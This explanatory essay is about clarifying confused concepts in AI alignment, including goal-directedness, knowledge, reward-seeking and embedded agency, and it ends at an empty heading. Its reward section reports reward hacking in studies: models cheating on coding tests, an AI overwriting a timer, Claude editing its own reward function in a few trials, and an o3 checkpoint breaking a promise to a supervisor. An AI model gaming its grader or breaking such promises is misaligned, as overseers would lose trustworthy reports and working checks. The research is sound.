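# Working techniques for clarifying concepts about AI agents

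## What it means to clarify a concept about AI agents

Conceptual clarification is research that makes a confused idea clear enough to reason with. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, most of the confused ideas are everyday concepts that researchers apply to machines, such as "goal", "knowledge", "optimizer" and "deception". Many arguments about AI risk depend on these words, but nobody has defined them well enough to settle disputes about particular systems. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, also call this work deconfusion. *Deconfusion*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong last edited in May 2026, defines the term both narrowly, as a branch of alignment research, and broadly, as such work on any subject. Some researchers make it their main occupation. *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training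 program MATS, lists agency, optimization, trust and meaning among the concepts Demski is trying to clarify.

According to *vacuum cleaners annotated*, a page from Stanford University's AI100 study, robot vacuums now build a three-dimensional model of the house as they clean. Suppose one has also logged, over a year, the hours when the living room is empty, and cleans during those hours. Two engineers can read the same code and the same memory and still disagree about whether it knows anything about its owner. One says it does, because the log tracks the owner's habits and the machine acts on it. The other says it doesn't, because the machine holds a table of times and nothing in it stands for a person. Both expect the machine to do exactly the same things tomorrow, and inspecting it again will not settle their disagreement.

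In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a dispute as verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language that describes them. The classic example, which Chalmers also uses in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, comes from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People who disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel can settle the dispute by separating two meanings of "going round". The man has passed to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but he has not passed its front, side and back.

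The vacuum is a harder case than the squirrel because neither engineer could easily say what would have to be true of a machine for it to "know" something, whereas both meanings in the squirrel case were clear as soon as anyone asked for them. The answer may also have practical consequences. Alex Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, tests definitions of knowledge on a robot vacuum, and says he might switch his own off if it had unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated grasp of human psychology.

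Expert opinion does not settle such questions either. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro and colleagues (2024) asked philosophers and computer scientists whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, know things in practice. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. This increase suggests that some respondents were judging the models available at the time, not just the meaning of "know". The two professions therefore probably disagree about both the facts and the word, but the percentages alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

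### Deconfusion and its application

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, described deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity equals infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and find that 8 equals 0. Soares writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out what it means for one infinite collection to be as large as another. On their account, infinity minus infinity has no definite answer, so the child can't subtract infinity from both sides. At twenty, Soares could avoid the mistake without Cantor's ability because he could learn what others had already worked out.

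Soares also described a confusion he could not resolve, about what it means for a system to be "reasoning about the real world". He suspected that some dangers arise only once a system does this. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the world's best players at chess and Go, reason only about a board. Ancient humans reasoned well about the world without any idea of physical equations, so the phrase cannot mean that the possibilities a system considers literally include reality as physics describes it. Perhaps it means that the system builds small internal representations of the whole of reality, but that does not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should count and a chessboard should not.

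Soares's description identifies a symptom of confusion but gives no procedure for removing it, and people who talk nonsense by accident do not usually notice. In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) tried to say more, starting from a list of the forms that confusion takes. On Shimi's account, deconfusion dissolves a confusion by reducing the idea to others that are less confused and better understood, with an application in mind, meaning the purpose for which someone is clarifying the concept. Some early readers objected that plenty of good conceptual work has no application. Shimi replied that anything can count as one, including curiosity. Taken literally, this means the requirement excludes nothing, but it is still useful in practice because a researcher who has named the purpose can tell when a definition is good enough and can stop looking for the essence of the word.

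Shimi had learned this slowly while working on "goal-directedness", the degree to which a system's behavior or internal workings aim at some outcome. Shimi's *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021) describes four uses of the word, each of which requires something different from its definition.

Arguments about AI risk often hold that most goals lead a capable system to the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. For use in these arguments, a definition of goal-directedness has to be broad enough to cover every system that could have such subgoals. A second use is to replace the idealized agent that acts optimally, which theorists like to reason about but no one builds for hard tasks. Even AlphaGo does not play perfect Go. Here the definition should count an average chess player who is really trying to win as goal-directed, so it cannot simply measure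 skill. The third use concerns inner alignment, the problem that training, which is itself a search for a high-scoring system, may produce a system that pursues its own target. Shimi wanted goal-directedness to guarantee that the known arguments about this danger apply, so the definition must be narrow enough to exclude every system for which they fail. Finally, a system built to do what its overseer would approve of should count as less goal-directed than one that maximizes a fixed score.

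The first and third demands conflict, because the first favors a wide class of systems and the third a narrow one. Shimi treats all four demands as constraints on a single definition, but one definition may not be able to meet them all. Someone who needs only the first could accept a loose definition that would be useless for the third. Shimi had earlier argued for starting from philosophical intuitions about goals instead of from uses, and admits that this wasted time because it gave no way to tell whether a digression was relevant and hid the research directions that the uses suggest.

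The right definition of "know" also depends on its purpose. In a discussion below his essay, Flint explains that stored video of the household would worry him less than knowledge that the vacuum is ready to act on. A family afraid of leaked footage would have the opposite priority, so the right definition for them would count every recording as knowledge. Flint says his answers may be of no use beyond his own question about AI.

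Once a researcher has fixed a purpose and a precise definition, whether a given machine satisfies that definition is usually a question of fact. The choice of definition is negotiable, and naming an application gives the parties a basis for negotiating. The positions of Rajcic and Søgaard and of Flint are therefore closer than they look. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse counts as wanting cheese if it wants cheese tomorrow, or only with olives. They argue that what counts is negotiable, and that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Flint grants that knowledge exists relative to a goal but doubts that it is entirely relative. He asks whether there is really no objective difference between an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, which any intelligent species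 could decode, and an ordinary rock from space.

### Definitions, languages and translations

Shimi distinguishes three products of this work. The most direct is a clearer definition of the concept, which Shimi calls a handle because it lets people take hold of an idea and examine it. One example is Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking, which applies to simple formal models of decision-making and connects power-seeking with acting optimally. A handle can also be much rougher, such as a list of typical examples, or a story about how an AI system might fail, provided the story makes some part of the concept more specific. Shimi thinks anyone can produce a formal definition with some practice. The hard part is arguing that it captures the concept, and that the same argument would not support a different definition equally well.

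Sometimes the clearer terms do not exist yet, and researchers have to build a new language before they can define anything. Shimi's examples include *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that divided the alignment problem in a new way. It introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a system that is produced by a search process and runs a search of its own. The new vocabulary has been influential but not especially clear, and Shimi reports that people constantly complain about the term.

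A translation links the confused subject to a field that people already understand, so nobody has to invent a new language. Claude Shannon did this in his master's thesis, which connected electrical circuits with Boolean logic, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two switches in a row act as "and", because current flows only if both are closed, while two switches side by side act as "or". An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit by simplifying its formula. Shimi knew of no example from AI alignment.

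These products call for different tests. A handle should fit the original intuitions and help with the application. A language is worth having if people can build good handles with it, and a translation is judged by the handle it provides or makes possible. Shimi concludes that conceptual work is easier to check than its reputation suggests. This is partly true of usefulness, but fit with intuition is harder to check because confused people have conflicting intuitions. Shimi also wrote that the account had not yet proved useful enough to serve as the definition of deconfusion.

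### Basic notions

Most of the techniques rely on a few technical notions, which the mouse example illustrates. An agent is a system that makes decisions in an environment to pursue some objective. Here the agent is the mouse and the environment is a maze with cheese in it. The words "decision" and "objective" are themselves disputed, so for now "agent" is a label for whatever the researcher has chosen to treat as the decision-maker.

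A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, given what it observes. "At every fork, turn toward the stronger smell" is a policy, and so is "always turn left". A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, it might assign 1 if the mouse eats the cheese and 0 if it goes hungry. Researchers use utility functions to write down a goal, without assuming that the mouse itself represents these numbers.

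A probability distribution lists the possibilities and gives each a chance, with the chances adding up to 1. If the mouse turns toward the cheese nine times in ten, the distribution over its turns is 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose this one turn decides whether it eats. Its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their chances, is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. An optimal policy makes expected utility as high as possible. Here, that means always turning toward the cheese, which gives an expected utility of 1.

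Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. If a mouse is looking for cheese that is equally likely to be on the left or right, it starts with one bit of uncertainty about the cheese's position. A smell that always reveals the correct side has one bit of mutual information with that position, but if a draft scatters the smell completely, the mutual information is zero.

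A causal diagram shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows. In the maze, arrows run from the cheese's position to the smell, from the smell to the mouse's turn, and from the turn to whether the mouse eats. A fourth runs directly from the cheese's position to whether the mouse eats, because the same turn succeeds or fails depending on where the cheese is. The direction of an arrow shows what an intervention would change. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's turn, but pushing the mouse the other way doesn't move the cheese. Statistics about cheese and turns would show only that the two are correlated. Tom Everitt and colleagues devised a version for agents, the causal influence diagram, which marks decisions with rectangles and utilities with diamonds. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the basic version assumes a single agent. If two mice each respond to the other's choice,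 the arrows can form a loop, and the usual calculations no longer work.

### The order of the techniques

A researcher starting on a confused word might proceed in this order:

1. Write the confusion down, including the examples that cause trouble.
2. Ask what must be true of a system for the word to apply to it.
3. Demand a formal definition, one in mathematics or code that gives a verdict without further judgment.
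4. Look for counterexamples, cases where the definition gives the wrong verdict, especially among extreme cases.
5. Prove what follows from the definition.
6. Build a toy world, a very small and fully specified model that keeps only the feature under study.
7. Alternate between proposing a method that uses the concept and telling concrete stories of how that method could fail.

In practice, researchers interleave these steps. They usually return to step 2 after finding a counterexample at step 4, and a failed attempt at a proof can reveal a condition missing from the definition. Someone without a definition may do best to start with the toy world.

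## Writing a confusion down

Shimi describes confusion about a word as a nagging feeling, usually without a clear statement of what is confusing, and counts producing that statement as part of the deconfusion. Writing helps because conflicting thoughts tend to come up at different times, and nobody compares them until they are written down together.

Even someone who has thought hard about a word can miss the confusion it causes. Reinforcement learning scores a system's behavior with a number, the reward, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argued that systems trained this way will generally not end up with reward itself as their main goal. When language models later learned to cheat on coding tests, people called this "reward hacking". Turner drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions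 had failed, then remembered that the essay had not been about that kind of cheating. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner blames the word "reward" for the mistake.

Shimi notes that if a textbook already answers all of someone's questions about a subject, that person just needs time to study it, so this work is unnecessary.

### Six kinds of confusion

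Incoherence is one of Shimi's six examples of confusion. It means saying one thing about a concept and later saying the opposite, so that the two statements imply opposite conclusions about the same case. A researcher might say that a thermostat has no goal, because nothing in it compares alternatives, and later say that a simple robot has one, because it keeps correcting its course toward the same spot. But a thermostat also keeps correcting toward the same temperature, so by the second reason it has a goal.

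Sometimes the intuitions are compatible but too varied to combine, which Shimi calls having too many threads. For example, according to *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses*, a summary of a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin, alignment researchers use the word "agent" in senses from reinforcement learning, biology and the philosophy of mind. In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever selects the actions. One definition that draws on biology excludes any system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside, which rules out much of what reinforcement learning calls an agent. People with this problem can classify many cases but can't give a rule beyond listing them.

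A person can also shift between meanings without noticing. In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone makes a bold claim, then retreats to a modest one under criticism while keeping the same words. Shimi argues that people do this to themselves, as Turner nearly did with "reward". A writer can detect the shift by choosing one meaning and substituting it wherever the word appears. If a sentence that seemed obvious now looks false, the word had a different meaning there.

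Underdeterminacy means that the intuitions cover only a small part of the cases. You can recognize it when you have nothing to say about a new case. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. Ordinary ideas about "my action" don't settle whether one robot should reason as if its decision controls both, because those ideas come from people who have no exact copies.

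Neither of the two engineers who disagreed about whether a robot vacuum knows its owner's habits could name a crux. A crux is a claim that matters enough that if a person changed their mind about it, they would also change their mind about the whole dispute.

Finally, the available language may be inadequate. Standard theories describe an agent as choosing the action with the best outcome. This assumes a function from actions to outcomes and an agent outside it. If the agent is part of the world, its choice is also a fact about that world, and it is unclear what "choosing" means. In such cases, adding a new term doesn't help, because the same problem appears in every restatement.

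Shimi's list is an example of what Shimi calls an extensive definition, which defines a concept by listing examples. Shimi recommends this technique as a first step or for uses that don't require much formality. It resembles listing the outputs a program should give for certain inputs before writing the program. Many concepts could fit a short list of examples, just as many programs could pass those checks. The six kinds also overlap, and Shimi offers no evidence about how common each is.

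### From a vague worry to a question

A person who notices these signs can write the confusion down using the following procedure. The troublesome word may be obvious from the start, but if not, one can look for terms that recur in failed arguments.

1. Write down the sentences one is inclined to assert, including those that seem too obvious to write.
2. Mark the pairs that conflict.
3. List clear examples of the concept and clear non-examples, and keep the doubtful cases separate.
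4. Rewrite each sentence without the word.
5. State a question whose answer would change something.

LessWrong calls the rewriting step *Rationalist Taboo* and describes it as prohibiting a word and all its synonyms, so that people have to spell out what they mean in the context. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* gives an example from baseball. One has to describe a bat as a long, tapering wooden rod, narrow enough at one end for a person to grip and swing, rather than just find another name for it.

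### Do reinforcement learning agents want reward?

Someone who believes that "reinforcement learning agents want reward" might write down these sentences:

- Reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward.
- If training selects for something, the agent will want it.
- Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people have other priorities.
- A robot that gets reward for putting trash away wants the trash put away.
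- Language models that cheat on coding tests want reward.
- All goals amount to maximizing some reward.

The general rule about selection conflicts most clearly with the remark about evolution. Turner uses evolution to show that the rule is invalid, and adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. The trash robot's training would likewise look the same whether the robot cared about trash or reward, so that example also conflicts with the original belief.

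The claim about all goals is a problem for a different reason. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls it the reward hypothesis and counts it among the field's dogmas. If it is true, every agent with a goal can be described as maximizing some reward, and we can know this about a model without inspecting it. A worry about a particular model therefore has to be about the specific reward its developers used to train it.

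AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to pick the actions with the highest expected total reward, is a clear example of an agent that wants reward. A clear non-example is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a system that did the right thing for the wrong reason. A doubtful case comes from the comments below Turner's later essay. An AI asked to minimize a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One commenter thought this looked like hacking the reward itself. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and suggested drawing the causal chain from the world to the reward and marking where the AI intervenes.

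For the rewriting step, Turner replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains the trash robot by pressing a button that has this effect. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button, when the training has strengthened its habits of finding and picking up trash. The new term removes the suggestion of pleasure, but it is not neutral, because it describes only what the signal does during training and so makes Turner's conclusion sound natural. A fuller description of the simplest policy-gradient method, the family of algorithms that Turner had in mind, is this:

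new weights = old weights + step size × score × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

The weights are the numbers that determine the system's policy. The score controls how much they change, and the policy may never observe it. With this in view, the original belief separates into several claims:

- Training makes high-scoring actions more likely.
- The trained system finds unintended ways to score well.
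- The trained system changes its behavior when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change.
- The trained system would give up the task to raise the score itself, for example by overwriting the program that computes it.

The claim about training is true by design, and researchers have often seen systems score well in unintended ways. These facts neither establish nor rule out that a system tracks its grader or would sacrifice the task for the score. An algorithm that does not itself optimize reward can produce a system that does. A respondent to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* points out that evolution cannot plan, yet it produced people who plan explicitly to win at Go.

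Turner cites an experiment on whether a model will give up the task for the score. Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment tested one route to a higher score, in one setup. Turner has also withdrawn part of the 2022 argument, which held that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system knew what reward was. But language models know the concept before reinforcement learning begins. Turner could find this premise and drop it because it was written down.

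The last step is to find a question that matters. In the comments on Turner's essay, one reader asked what anyone should do differently if an AI is a "true" reward optimizer and not just a system that games its tests. Another replied that protecting the reward mechanism would become more important, and that the usual worry that training will produce some unrelated goal would largely go away. So whether a system would give up the task for the score affects where safety effort should go.

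Højmark and colleagues tested whether models change their behavior when their beliefs about the grader change. A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave identically when both parties want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and the developer's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Documents about the grader alone would have made a change in behavior ambiguous, since a model might infer that the developers wanted the same thing.

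They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although finishing the task meant breaking the promise. A late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap widened during training.

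On this task, the late model depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. The result comes from a single training run and from models the researchers had altered with the documents. It also doesn't show whether such a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, because the definition that Højmark and colleagues adopt covers both. The finding is compatible with Turner's view that current models are not trying to maximize the literal reward signal, since that view concerns a different claim on the list.

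Rewriting makes sentences longer. Another commenter on Turner's essay admits to saying "RL makes the AI want to get reward" all the time, meaning that the AI does things that would make an untampered reward function return a higher value. The commenter would gladly switch to a phrase that was natural and not much longer. For cognitive science, Gomez-Lavin proposes collecting the working definitions that researchers use and tracking how they differ, instead of forcing a single replacement on everyone. He found that papers in that field often use a broad term in the abstract but measure something much narrower in the methods section, so the methods section is worth checking in papers about AI agents too.

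### Puzzles about agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* is a much longer attempt to write a confusion down. Demski and Garrabrant begin with an agent they feel they understand, Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen, he can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of material as everything around her.

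"Embedded Agency" sorts the resulting puzzles into four groups. One group, decision theory, concerns how Emmy can compare actions when her own choice is a fact about the world. If she is certain that she won't take an action, she gives it a probability of zero, and the usual formula for its consequences divides zero by zero. This leads to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may reason its way into taking $5 when it could have $10.

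Embedded world-models concerns how Emmy can represent a world that is bigger than she is. Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of possible worlds and discards those that conflict with the evidence, but Emmy can't store even one complete and accurate possible world. Robust delegation is about building or becoming a more intelligent successor. The original agent decides what to build, but the successor may be clever enough to manipulate the original. Subsystem alignment, the remaining group, concerns conflict among an agent's own parts. A part that Emmy creates only to make money might propose plans that make money and wreck everything else she cares about. Such parts can also arise by accident when she searches a large space of possible solutions.

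Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the groups as separate problems. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she consists of parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which blurs the boundary between her output and the rest of the world. They chose puzzles by what seemed most conceptually confusing, and they don't try to link each one to a particular failure of future AI systems. Their concern is that researchers have the wrong basic concepts for thinking about agency. Comparing Alexei with Emmy identifies the assumptions that fail, and others can use the same method on other concepts. The comparison doesn't rank which failures matter most in practice, a debate Demski and Garrabrant deliberately leave aside.

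### Turning intuitions into tests

Researchers who reviewed the literature on goal-directedness in 2021 started from the opposite end. Instead of contrasting two agents, they collected what people had already written about the concept and turned the recurring intuitions into tests for any future definition:

- **Goals.** The possible goals must not include every utility function. Otherwise even a rock qualifies, since one can write a function that gives 1 to exactly what the rock does and 0 to everything else.
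- **Explanation.** A definition should come with a way to explain behavior by goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the more such explanations should improve on mechanical ones in accuracy or efficiency.
- **Generalization.** More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- **Far-sightedness.** More goal-directed systems should pursue goals over longer timescales.
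- **Competence.** A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but its efficiency in pursuing the goal should increase with goal-directedness.

The reviewers did not endorse all these intuitions. Far-sightedness, for example, comes mostly from writing on AI risk, and neuroscientists call short-term behavior goal-directed. The tests were still specific enough to expose gaps in existing proposals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps predict what it does, passed most of the tests but left undefined what a goal is and how much the prediction has to improve. Vanessa Kosoy's fully formal proposal did well on efficiency but didn't cover long-term consequences.

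One reader objected that, since the purpose was to assess arguments about AI risk, researchers should look for a definition that makes those arguments work and conclude that the arguments are wrong if none exists. The reviewers replied that proving this would be very hard, and that they were betting on the collected intuitions being representative. The objection has force, because five widely shared intuitions could all be irrelevant to the danger. Shimi's later emphasis on applications is in line with it.

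Later work has made some of these choices explicit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal measure that can work with one known utility function or a chosen class of them, so the person using it decides which goals to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard criticize such approaches for assuming that researchers can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to test.

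### Definitions or examples

In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, John Wentworth (2024) thinks that a definition in nonmathematical writing is usually a mistake and that a few examples would work better. Wentworth says this is especially true for people who think defining their terms makes them rigorous without doing any mathematics. The exception is work that leads up to mathematics, where people need informal thinking to work out which definitions to formalize.

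The rest of the essay explains how a definition can fail to convey any information. A landlord who defines a big dog as one that isn't small, and a small dog as one that isn't big, hasn't settled which dogs are big. Circular definitions can still be informative. The equations x = y − 1 and y = x/2 define each variable by the other, yet together they give x = −2 and y = −1. With x = y − 1 and y = x + 1, however, the second equation repeats the first, so x can be any number. "An agent is a system that pursues goals, and a goal is what an agent pursues" fails in the same way as the landlord's definition.

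Commenters defended informal definitions. One argued that a rough definition, labeled as approximate and given with examples, helps readers get started. In materials science, the same commenter had found that people used words such as "nanotech" so inconsistently that every useful conversation had to begin by defining them. Another thought a definition should bring out the central point of a concept, even if it doesn't pick out exactly the right things.

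Wentworth's advice works well for a reader who needs only the general idea, but it is too strong for a researcher dealing with doubtful cases. AIXI and the coin-game agent illustrate wanting and not wanting reward, but they don't settle whether a model that cheats on its coding tests wants it. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking in ordinary words, as the degree to which a model's behavior depends causally on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. An experimenter can work out from that definition what to change and what to measure.

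## Asking what must be true of a system for a word to apply

A programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" hasn't shown that the program understands anything. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint about his own field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He called such labels wishful mnemonics and thought they misled the programmer more than anyone else. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

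*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples. A program might store the link "HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND" and so appear to contain a fact about happiness. If a programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the link becomes "HAPPINESS is a G1073". The program works exactly as before, but it no longer appears to know much about happiness.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell quotes McDermott's warning and finds that the habit persists decades later. One of her examples is a remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players. She also objects to naming tests after reading comprehension or language understanding, because she thinks the tests don't measure those general abilities.

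Renaming removes an impression that the program hasn't earned, but it doesn't tell anyone what would earn it. For that, one has to say which facts about a system would make the word true of it and which would make it false:

1. Write a sentence that applies the word to one particular system.
2. List facts that would make the sentence true, and beside each one a fact that would make it false.
3. Decide how to check each fact, whether by watching the system, by changing its situation or by examining its internals.
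4. Cross out the facts that don't matter for the application.

For a robot vacuum that logs when the living room is empty, the sentence might be "it knows when its owner is out", and the list might look like this:

| Condition | Would make it true | Would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | It cleans when the owner is out | Its cleaning hours have nothing to do with the owner's absences |
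| Causal | If the owner's working hours changed, it would come to clean at other times | It would keep to the old hours |
| Internal | Its memory tracks the owner's absences, and the scheduling program uses that record | It keeps a record that the scheduling program never reads |

A vacuum with a factory timer that happens to suit its owner meets the behavioral condition but not the causal one. Two engineers who disagree about whether the word applies can now say which condition they care about, and each condition can be checked.

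### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a causal definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if someone widens the pipe, so it doesn't count as an agent.

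Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese should start choosing left. If it keeps choosing right, it fails the test, however much cheese it was getting before.

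A change tests whether the mouse adapts only if the mouse has a chance to find out about it. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish between a change that holds over many trials, so that the mouse can learn from it, and a change that the experimenter makes in a single trial after the mouse has settled on its policy.

Similar experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the cheese now arrives at random, regardless of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. A researcher can run such tests on every variable to work out which are decisions and which are utilities, without assuming either in advance. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including the demanding one that every agent chooses optimally after every change.

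Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would act differently had its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat on its own is not an agent by this test, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that come from reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

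That is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether a finished product is dangerous. The definition is easier to apply to people, because we can tell them that their actions now have different effects. By the same reasoning, a language model that stops using a command after reading that it now deletes files should count as adapting, even without retraining.

Kenton and colleagues used the definition to find a gap in an earlier safety argument. A system that recommends content can earn more clicks by nudging users toward extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, and other colleagues had earlier proposed scoring the system on predicted clicks from a model of the user instead of real clicks. They drew a causal diagram and concluded that a system scored this way has no incentive to change the user's opinions.

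The adaptation test is whether the system would have learned a different policy if people had reacted differently to the content. If the developers fitted the user model to past clicks, as is common, the policy would have been different, because different reactions would have changed the model's predictions. By this test, such a system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The earlier diagram couldn't settle the question because it looks the same whether or not the developers fitted the user model this way.

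The procedure can give wrong results when agents cooperate. If a person and a robot assistant share a single utility, it merges them into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a mistake. The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes in the diagram. If the true utility is missing, the procedure labels the direct causes of that utility as utilities instead.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

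MacDermott and colleagues state a behavioral condition. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decision to study and a utility function that the system may be pursuing.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
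3. Among these model policies, find the one that best predicts what the system really does.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

In symbols, the goal-directedness of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log m(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

m is one of the model policies from step 2, and the maximum is the value for the best one. D is the choice the system makes, n is the number of options it has, and the sum runs over all its decisions. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. "MEG" stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

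Suppose that a mouse at a fork can see which branch has the cheese, and takes that branch nine times in ten. For a single choice, the model policies give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With a utility of 1 for cheese and 0 for none, the model that also picks the cheese nine times in ten has β = ln 9, or about 2.2, and it predicts the mouse best. Using logarithms to base 2, so that the answer is in bits, the score is

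0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

A mouse that flips a coin scores 0, and one that always takes the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a mouse that succeeds eight times in ten scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, which is about 0.28 bits.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best model then has half the β and makes the same predictions. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would give the mouse a higher goal-directedness score for "twice the cheese utility" than for the cheese utility, although these are the same goal.

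MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a simulated grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. They made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to three, and computed the score of an optimal policy for each version. The score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal. When they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the policy of an agent with a narrower goal. A high score therefore doesn't show that the system has the goal its designers had in mind.

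The result also depends on what the researcher includes in the model. Suppose a draft carries the smell of the cheese to the wrong branch one time in ten, and the mouse always follows the smell. If the diagram shows the mouse responding directly to the cheese's position, the mouse scores 0.53 bits. If the diagram includes the smell and treats it as the only thing the mouse observes, the mouse always makes the best choice it can and scores 1 bit. At the extreme, any system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little.

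MacDermott and colleagues also criticize *Discovering Agents*, to which two of them contributed. Its method requires someone to mark some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, but doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can therefore count as an agent in one diagram and not in another. But the causal approach has the advantage that it covers what happens when circumstances change. MEG measures prediction only in the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first step leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that applying MEG under interventions might fix this. MEG also has trouble with some degenerate cases, such as a maze with no cheese in it.

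### Separating willingness from ability

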